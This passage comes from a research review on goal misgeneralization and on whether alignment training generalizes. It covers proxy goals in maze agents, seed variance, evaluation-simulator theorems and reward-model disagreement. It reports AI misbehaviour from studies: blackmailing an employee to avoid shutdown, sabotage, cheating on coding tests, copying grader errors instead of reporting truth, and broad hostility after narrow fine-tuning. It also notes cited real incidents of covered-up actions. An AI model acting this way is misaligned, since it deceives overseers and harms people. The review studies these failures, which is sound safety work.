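Abdel Sadek and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the same agents a second time, under the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, they gave 1 point for the first visit to the corner, and in Cheese on a Dish, 1 point for reaching the dish. They used these points only for evaluation. Keys and Chests has no simple proxy score, so they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying. With at most three chests to open, an agent that carries more than three keys has probably collected too many.

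The proxy scores showed the opposite pattern to the true scores. Where agents seldom reached the cheese, they often reached the corner or the dish, so they could still navigate. They also did well on non-distinguishing levels. Both results make goal misgeneralization a much better explanation than incompetence.

Langosco and colleagues tried a more general method, applying their formal test of whether a system is an agent or a device to several kinds of scripted path in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a probability of 0.067 that a randomly wandering path came from an agent. It gave 0.9999 both for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and for one that led to its new position, so the reward is needed to tell the right goal from the wrong one.

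Measuring proxy return requires someone to have guessed the proxy. The grid calculation avoids this by treating every accessible square as a possible goal, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also note that the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. For example, a classifier that mislabels a wolf on bare ground may be poor at recognizing wolves, or it may have learned to detect snow instead.

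### Many skill levels or one

A developer who wants the model with the right goal usually has to choose among candidates of similar skill, like the twenty near-equal models. Correlation studies mix models of different skill levels, which can produce a strong correlation that doesn't help the developer choose among similar ones.

In a hypothetical group of twenty agents, ten are barely trained and succeed in 20% of ordinary mazes and 10% of mazes that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The other ten are skilled and succeed in 95% of ordinary mazes. Five of the skilled agents pursue the intended goal and succeed in 90% of the distinguishing mazes, while the other five pursue the proxy and succeed in 30%. Across all twenty agents, the correlation between the two success rates is 0.76, but the score on ordinary mazes only separates skilled agents from unskilled ones. A developer who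 uses that score to choose among the skilled agents has an even chance of picking one with the wrong goal.

Some positive correlation is almost inevitable in such a mixed pool, because an agent that can't get through a maze can't reach the cheese, wherever it is. In image classification, the inverse correlations were clearer when researchers compared similar models, such as checkpoints of one network. The goal misgeneralization experiments leave open whether goals show an inverse correlation among equally skilled agents.

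No published study appears to plot return on the training distribution against pursuit of the intended goal across many agents, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues come close. They found that return on non-distinguishing levels was high for every training method and nearly every value of α, while return on distinguishing levels varied from low to high. On a scatter plot, these agents would form roughly a vertical line, which Teney and colleagues associate with underspecification. However, the results are averages over several training runs, and the agents trained on different mixes of levels, whereas a developer's candidates would more often share the same training data.

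Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) come closest to providing the missing plot in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. Their scatter plots show how often each agent chose one object over another, against the average number of steps it needed to reach an object. A trained agent typically needs 4 steps, and one that moves at random needs 96.

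The number of steps comes from the shifted test, so the plots compare an agent's preference with its competence after the shift, not with its training return. They show that competent agents can have opposite preferences. After 100 agents had learned to reach a yellow line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the green line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent. All 100 had trained until their learning levelled off, so their training returns were probably too similar to predict which they would choose.

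### Does the pool contain the intended goal?

No selection rule can help if every candidate has learned the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. If twenty CoinRun agents differ only in their seeds and all run to the right, the developer has to change the training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found more variety, at least in the colour experiment. The 100 agents they trained to reach a yellow line differed only in their random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. In the original choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. In a version with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference.

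They explain this by how computers encode colour. Yellow consists of full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Training rewards both equally, and the random seed determines which one the agent uses. An agent that relies on green will pursue a green line but barely detect a red one. The apparent preference for colour over shape may partly reflect this arbitrary choice. However, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

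They also found a problem with the 89% result. The original game shrinks the image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time, so some of the agents that "preferred" the gem may never have had a red line in view. Agents still preferred the gem in the simplified maze, where both objects were always visible, so the original finding is weaker than it looked but probably not an artefact.

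Random seeds can also produce rare exceptions. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 512 produces a particular preference, a pool of twenty runs has only about a 4% chance of including it. A developer who wanted such an agent would need hundreds of runs and a test to identify it.

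Differences in training history may produce more variety than seeds do. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents on one object and then on a second. The agents kept favouring the colour or shape of the first object even when the second had neither. For each of eight second objects, twelve agents had the same final task but differed in what they had first learned to reach. A model that predicted the agents' choices from the last stage of training alone did worse than one that used both stages.

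In these mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, which other researchers have also found to favour shape. They trained each agent with a single seed, so they can't say how much retraining it with another seed would have changed its preferences.

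## Can a test on the training distribution tell the intended goal from a proxy?

Researchers exposed wrong goals in those experiments by testing agents outside the training distribution. Testing inside it would be easier, because a developer already has plenty of such inputs and knows the right answers. Whether such a test can tell the intended goal from a proxy depends mostly on how many inputs in the training distribution would lead the two goals to produce different behavior.

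### How far apart the scores can be

Suppose model A has the intended goal, model B has the proxy goal, and they do equally well on every input that doesn't distinguish the two. Let q be the share of distinguishing inputs in the training distribution. The difference between their true scores is then

score(A) − score(B) = q · (a − b),

where a and b are the success rates of A and B on distinguishing inputs. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the scores can't differ by more than q. In the earlier kitchen example, q was 0.001 and the limit was 0.1 percentage points. If q is zero, A and B have exactly the same score. A larger test would measure that score more precisely, but there would still be no difference to find.

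A difference between the goals that is too small to find in testing probably matters little if the model will only receive inputs like those in training. A kitchen robot that empties the sink would then fail in one home in a thousand, and the developer could decide whether the price of a few watches is acceptable. But the difference could matter a lot if inputs that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy become common later.

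### How many tests it takes

If a fraction q of inputs distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the chance that n random test inputs include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a developer needs about 3/q tests, which is 3,000 if q is 0.001 and 3 million if q is one in a million.

Seeing one is not the same as noticing it. If both models succeed about 90% of the time, 3,000 tests produce some 300 ordinary failures for each model, and B has about three more. A developer who compares only the average scores has to detect a gap of size q among all those ordinary failures. With a separate random sample for each model, the standard formula gives

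n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 / q² ≈ 1.4 / q²

tests per model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table assumes that A always succeeds on distinguishing inputs and B always fails, which makes the gap as large as it can be.

| Share of distinguishing inputs (q) | Tests to see one, with 95% probability | Tests per model to detect the gap in average scores |
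|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 14,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1.4 trillion |

With 10,000 tests per model, a common size, and q at 0.001, A has only about a 59% chance of getting the higher score.

Testing both models on the same inputs helps. If A and B differed only on inputs that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the first such input would show which model has the intended goal, and about 3,000 tests would be enough. But real models also disagree on ordinary inputs. If they disagree on 7% of those and each is right in half of the disagreements, detecting the gap still takes about 560,000 shared tests. The developer could instead read through the disagreements, but 3,000 inputs would produce about 210 ordinary disagreements and three that reveal the goal, and the developer would have to recognize those three.

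All this assumes that A and B are equally skilled, which they rarely are, even if they differ only in their random seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on a single task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set, so most of their validation lead was luck. The paper estimates that the runs' true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, twice the 0.1-point gap that the difference in goals produces when q is 0.001. If skill varies that much and independently of the goal, A's true score is higher than B's only about 63% of the time, and no amount of testing can improve on that. For BERT-large, a larger model whose true error rates had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, the figure is 51%.

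The seed also affected results in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which reports repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed. Scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points on the 1,000-question test.

### When the answer key follows the proxy

The calculation so far also assumes that the test's labels are right. Suppose each distinguishing input has two possible answers, A always gives the intended one, and B always gives the proxy's. If a share e of the labels on these inputs follows the proxy, A scores 1 − e on them and B scores e. The gap becomes

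q · (1 − 2e).

For example, a grader might judge the robot's work by looking only at the sink. When the dirty dishes are on the table, this grader marks B as successful. If 30% of the labels on distinguishing inputs are wrong in this way, the gap shrinks to 0.4q, and detecting it takes about 8.8 million tests per model instead of 1.4 million. The gap disappears at 50%. Above that, B has the higher true score, so more testing makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

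These errors are worse than random ones because they occur on the inputs that could have revealed the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof relies on rewards being correct in situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

### A proof for ambiguous training environments

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the case where q is zero. They study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its developers can't check. They represent the system's environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the system's decision, and another is the utility, the quantity that training rewards. They call a system robustly capable on a set of distributions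 if it acts optimally under each of them.

The proof uses two definitions:

- A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U.

Friedl and colleagues show that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the method may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. They consider an agent that optimizes Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so training may produce it. Under the distribution where the two objectives diverge, it keeps optimizing Ũ and performs very badly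 according to U.

Choosing among the finished agents by validation score wouldn't help, since this agent already has the highest possible score. The proof also holds under a weaker condition than ambiguity, that every policy optimal for Ũ is optimal for U. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a non-distinguishing situation.

Friedl and colleagues then apply the result to honesty. In one example, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would conclude both fit the data perfectly. The two policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator, and prove that training may produce one whenever the evaluator makes no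 mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere.

A second theorem covers evaluators who already make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what it can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. For a question with two possible answers, the mistakes are learnable by an agent that knows the truth when the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some recognizable kind of input. This is the same threshold as e = 0.5, applied to each kind of input separately. A capable model could therefore outscore both A and B by telling the truth where graders tend to be right and copying them where they tend to be wrong.

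The title claims more than the theorems prove. The first two results apply only to training methods that are "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, the method could produce either one. They show that developers can't rule out the bad agent, but not how likely it is, and they would hold even if it appeared in only one run in a billion. They don't apply to a method with a known tendency towards the honest agent.

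The model also makes several simplifications. The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and each question is about the value of one variable. The model defines robust capability as exactly optimal behaviour, which no real system achieves. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the best policy depends on the distribution and that the agent's answers affect only its reward. Most of these simplifications make the developers' task easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to make the validation score distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The indifference assumption is an exception, because real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others.

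### Older evidence from repeated training

The proofs show that models with equal scores on the training distribution can behave differently outside it. Researchers have looked for such models by repeating the same training with different random seeds. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use models that are now far out of date.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might fail after a shift. In a structural failure, the model with the best score has to use the spurious feature, as with the cow detector that gained accuracy from grass. In an underspecification failure, a model that relies on the right features would have scored just as well. If all failures were structural, models that differ only in their random seeds should fail in the same way.

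They illustrate underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5% with the second. More data from the early weeks would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise but could not distinguish between the two epidemics.

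In a larger test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on ordinary images was at best weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted ones. This is compatible with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found, because they compared models of widely varying accuracy, while these 50 were almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

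The spread was much smaller for a more natural shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so the choice of seed hardly affected average accuracy. But two of the ResNets still disagreed on about 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes.

Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that nearly always appear together, so each model used a different selection of one variant per cluster. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between British and non-British results was 0.135, so picking the model that did best on British subjects was little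 better than picking one at random for non-British subjects.

The language experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) comes closer to a proxy goal. The researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

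A model can do well on MNLI by answering "it follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This rule fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which have the same words but different meanings. On such pairs in the HANS test set, models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If these pairs made up one in a thousand MNLI examples, they would separate the best and worst models by less than 0.07 points, while the models' MNLI scores spanned 1.2 points.

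A developer with all 100 models could have found a much better one by testing them on HANS, but even the best was wrong on a third of these pairs. On other kinds of pairs, the models hardly differed. For example, every model wrongly accepted at least 96% of inferences like the one from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". The large variation that made this experiment famous appeared in only one of the six main categories of HANS. In the other five, the models scored fairly similarly, and in two of those they all scored poorly.

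*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work which found that the better and worse generalizers among the 100 models lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weight settings with low error, surrounded by settings with higher error. A developer might use this difference to sort candidates into groups, but would still need a test like HANS to learn which group relies on the shared-words rule.

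### Reward models that agree until developers use them

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score responses. Errors in the reward model can give the language model a wrong objective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five base models of each size with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 models in each group had nearly the same validation accuracy. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

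Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models as developers do, to pick the best of 16 responses to a prompt. On the summarization task and a dialogue task, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties between good responses. But reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores, so near-ties can't explain all of the disagreements. When they used one reward model to train a language model, the reward models disagreed more and more about its responses as training went on.

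Combining the scores of several reward models helped, because a response then had to score well with all or most of them. It didn't help where the models shared a mistake. In one case, every reward model in the group gave a good score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. As the group grows, independent errors average out, leaving whatever bias the models share. Similarly, disagreement among a developer's twenty candidates suggests that training didn't fully determine what they learned, but if they agree, they may all have learned the same proxy.

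### Do newer models still vary?

Recent studies still find differences between seeds, though not everywhere. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models that started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and were trained on the same preference data. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. Part of this variance may be harmless. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the usual training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to a prompt, so two reward models can rank every response identically while one gives higher scores throughout.

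*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is more reassuring about overall performance. Across five seeds, the final language models' average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.006. The reward models were less stable on subtle preferences, with a reported variation of 0.072 between seeds. As with HANS, the average was stable even though results on a particular kind of input varied.

Two other papers from 2026 measure properties that accuracy doesn't capture:

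- *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three reinforcement-learning runs with the same accuracy-based reward. A measure of "behavioral dependence", part of an assessment of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The sign changed with the seed, although three runs are too few to say how often that happens.
- *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) asks whether seeds that produce unusually robust networks on one test set also do so on another. "Certified" means that a mathematical proof rules out any small change to an input altering the answer. The correlation between test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but fell as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. A developer who picked a lucky seed for the second task might lose the advantage on the next batch of images.

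Language models trained from different random seeds may differ less as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models give to the next token (a word or part of a word). Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. If this trend continues at larger sizes, a developer's candidate models will differ less by chance. But models can converge on a proxy as easily as on the intended goal. Convergence was also slower and less reliable for infrequent tokens, and inputs that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may also be rare.

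### Does training itself prefer the intended goal?

A test might still be unnecessary. When two goals fit the data equally well, the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. If that bias reliably favoured the intended goal, every candidate would have it, and the developer could safely choose by validation score. The proofs don't rule this out, because they concern what training can produce, not what it usually produces.

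In 2026, researchers measured such preferences in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features, such as code with Spanish text versus English prose. In that example, "Is it code?" and "Is it Spanish?" both give the right answer for every training passage, so q is exactly zero. The researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules disagree, and it classified the passages by language.

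They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and trained twice on each pair, with the features matched up in opposite ways. Most of the results fitted a simple formula:

margin for feature 1 over feature 2 ≈ s₁ − s₂.

Each feature has a single strength s, like a chess player's rating. The margin is how much more strongly the model follows one feature than the other on the new combinations, measured in log-odds. When the researchers estimated the strengths without a given pair, they predicted that pair's winning feature correctly 92.4% of the time. Training therefore favors features in a consistent order, as the argument requires.

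Those preferences have little to do with what a designer is likely to want. The passage's language and "leetspeak", spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both affect the entire text. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and whether the writer refers to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In one pairing, lies always came with emotional language in training. The researchers gave the classifier an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier put it in the calm, truthful class, with odds of about 270 to 1.

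Designers can influence which feature the model prefers. When the researchers named the intended feature in the instructions during fine-tuning, the model relied on it more in the large majority of cases. With a 27-billion-parameter model, this worked well even for lying. This result is the best support in these experiments for relying on the learner, because developers of language models can often say what they want. However, they have to know that the feature needs naming. Naming some of the strongest features also made the model rely on them less.

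Counterexamples also helped. In these experiments, their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training data, so a figure like CoinRun's 2% may not apply to a dataset of a different size. The researchers also added every example of one of the two missing combinations, with labels that followed the weaker feature. For 69% of pairs, the model then handled the other missing combination correctly too. It failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other, mostly when the weaker one was a safety-related behaviour such as lying. A model that passes a test on one kind of distinguishing input may therefore still fail on another.

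When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data with a different seed sometimes changed which one the model learned, and about 40% of runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. A developer who trains twenty models with different seeds, hoping that one learns the intended goal, probably has the best chance in these cases. If the proxy is much stronger, all twenty models are likely to learn it.

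These results come from classifiers sorting passages that another AI model wrote, which is a different task from pursuing a goal. In a smaller set of tests, the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for instance to be truthful on one and to lie on the other. Where one feature was clearly stronger, the models' behaviour always depended on the feature that the classifiers had used. AI systems carried out most of the experimental work under human direction. The researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

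## Does good behaviour in language-model tests carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Good behaviour sometimes carries over to very different situations, but a good score on a behavioural test doesn't guarantee that it will. A language model that never blackmails anyone in a test may have learned a general principle, or it may have trained on hundreds of similar tests. Companies train the models they release to behave well in conversation and as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Several companies have measured how well the effects of this training carry over to unfamiliar situations.

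### What counts as out-of-distribution

Pretraining covers so much text that few subjects are entirely new to a language model. Researchers therefore usually define ID and OOD relative to alignment training, the later stage that trains the model in traits such as honesty and harmlessness. An ID test uses new scenarios of the same kind as those in alignment training. An OOD test might be a separate audit that looks for other kinds of misbehaviour or puts the model in a different role. Real use differs even more from alignment training, because users bring situations that no test designer thought of. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

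The same test can be in-distribution for one candidate and out-of-distribution for another. Suppose a developer trains one model on hundreds of stories about resisting blackmail and another on general ethics, then gives both a blackmail test. Equal scores would be more encouraging for the second model, because its score is evidence about an unfamiliar situation, while the first model's is close to a validation score.

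### Training on the test and training on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this comparison, made at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

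The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of dilemma after different kinds of extra training. Anthropic pretrained this model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in its pretraining data.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
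| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprising because every training example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the test. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues generated more thoughtful responses by adding instructions, for instance to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception. They then trained the model on these responses without the instructions.

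The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations. In each, a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helped the user think it through. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own, yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth as much data.

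A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour than the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The advice-trained model had the best overall audit result of the models compared. A developer with only the test scores would have had no reason to prefer the advice-trained model to the model from the fourth row, since both misbehaved about 1% of the time in the test.

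The improvement depended on how the advice was written as well as on its subject. To produce the training data, Claude wrote a scenario, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the resulting model misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than with no extra training. They conclude that explaining why an action is right often teaches more than demonstrating the action. The experiment supports this, although the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

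Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, where all the models started as Sonnet 4.

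### Documents and stories

Developers can also shape a model's behaviour by training it on documents about how AI systems behave, before it learns to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because the models had different earlier training.

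Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already been trained on constitutional documents, and used reinforcement learning to train each to refuse harmful requests. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, a second on the same number in which AIs choose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. The models were about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini (2025). All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

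The researchers tested the models at increasing distances from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional AIs, the models ranked as expected. The one with the good examples did best and the one with the bad examples did worst.
- In conversations, the two models with extra documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. One of these tests used real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to elicit deception.
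- On agent tasks, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

In one conversation test, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment failures may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever action the AI in them takes. Ranking the models by the multiple-choice questions would have been a poor guide to how they act as agents.

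The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic measured blackmail, which was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples beat its bad ones. Anthropic's documents also explained a whole set of values, whereas OpenAI's mostly described AIs choosing between two actions. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but Anthropic found that documents and later alignment training worked well together. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

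Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, is more pessimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents show that models can still misbehave seriously in real use after extensive alignment training, though not how often they do. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other scenarios.

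### When narrow training has broad effects

Training can also change far more than a developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

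At least two kinds of model fit training data made up of insecure code. One writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally, and the other behaves badly in general. We can't use more examples of insecure code to tell them apart, because both kinds would write it.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why training on a narrow task tends to produce broad misbehaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models misbehave broadly. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. A narrow solution therefore exists, but the general one had a lower loss for a change of the same size to the model's weights, and it was more robust when they perturbed the weights. If the general solution also has a lower loss on held-out medical questions,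 selecting for the lowest loss would favour the broadly misaligned model.

This preference for a general solution could help developers if it also extends to good behaviour. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that call for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then trained a model with these conversations in place of 5% of its usual reinforcement-learning data, and compared it with a model trained on only the usual data with the same amount of compute.

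The score on held-out conversations of the same kind rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The model also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness on health questions, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

A narrower version of the experiment is more informative about transfer, because Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the new conversations to health and then tested the model on other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A third model, trained on conversations covering all the subjects but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on a representative set of ten tests. The gains therefore seem to have come from the rewards for good behaviour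 rather than from the subjects of the conversations.

They also fine-tuned two models to give harmful medical advice, one already trained on the beneficial traits and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
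| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The two models' scores fell by similar amounts on the main medical test, but the first model's score fell more than six times as much as the second's on questions about its goals and values. The same bad data can therefore have very different effects depending on what a model learned earlier. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial traits, because long reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

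Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training had a similar influence. Before alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about a model specification, which describes how the developer wants a model to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. A developer therefore can't assume that two candidate models learned the same values because they had the same alignment data and scored similarly on it.

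### Reward models that preferred familiar text

A model can behave well on a very different test without having learned the intended goal. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using experiments on reward models whose task was to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. The experiments used 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for fine-tuning and another for testing.

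Some of the shifts were extreme. One reward model was based on LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023. After fine-tuning on Python programming instructions, it judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When fine-tuned instead on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones. These results might suggest that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

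Other distribution shifts tested whether reward models relied on particular proxies. In a simplified example, a prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to answer in capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn the assistant $100. Reward models often failed when a prompt offered such a payment for a wrong answer. They tended to prefer responses that resembled what a person on the internet might write, including responses with human biases and motives.

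Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models typically preferred responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. This partly explains their success on history questions, where the correct answer is often also the more probable one. Adding an offer of $100 to the prompt is a smaller change than moving from Python to history, but it is much more likely to make this proxy and the intended goal favour different responses.

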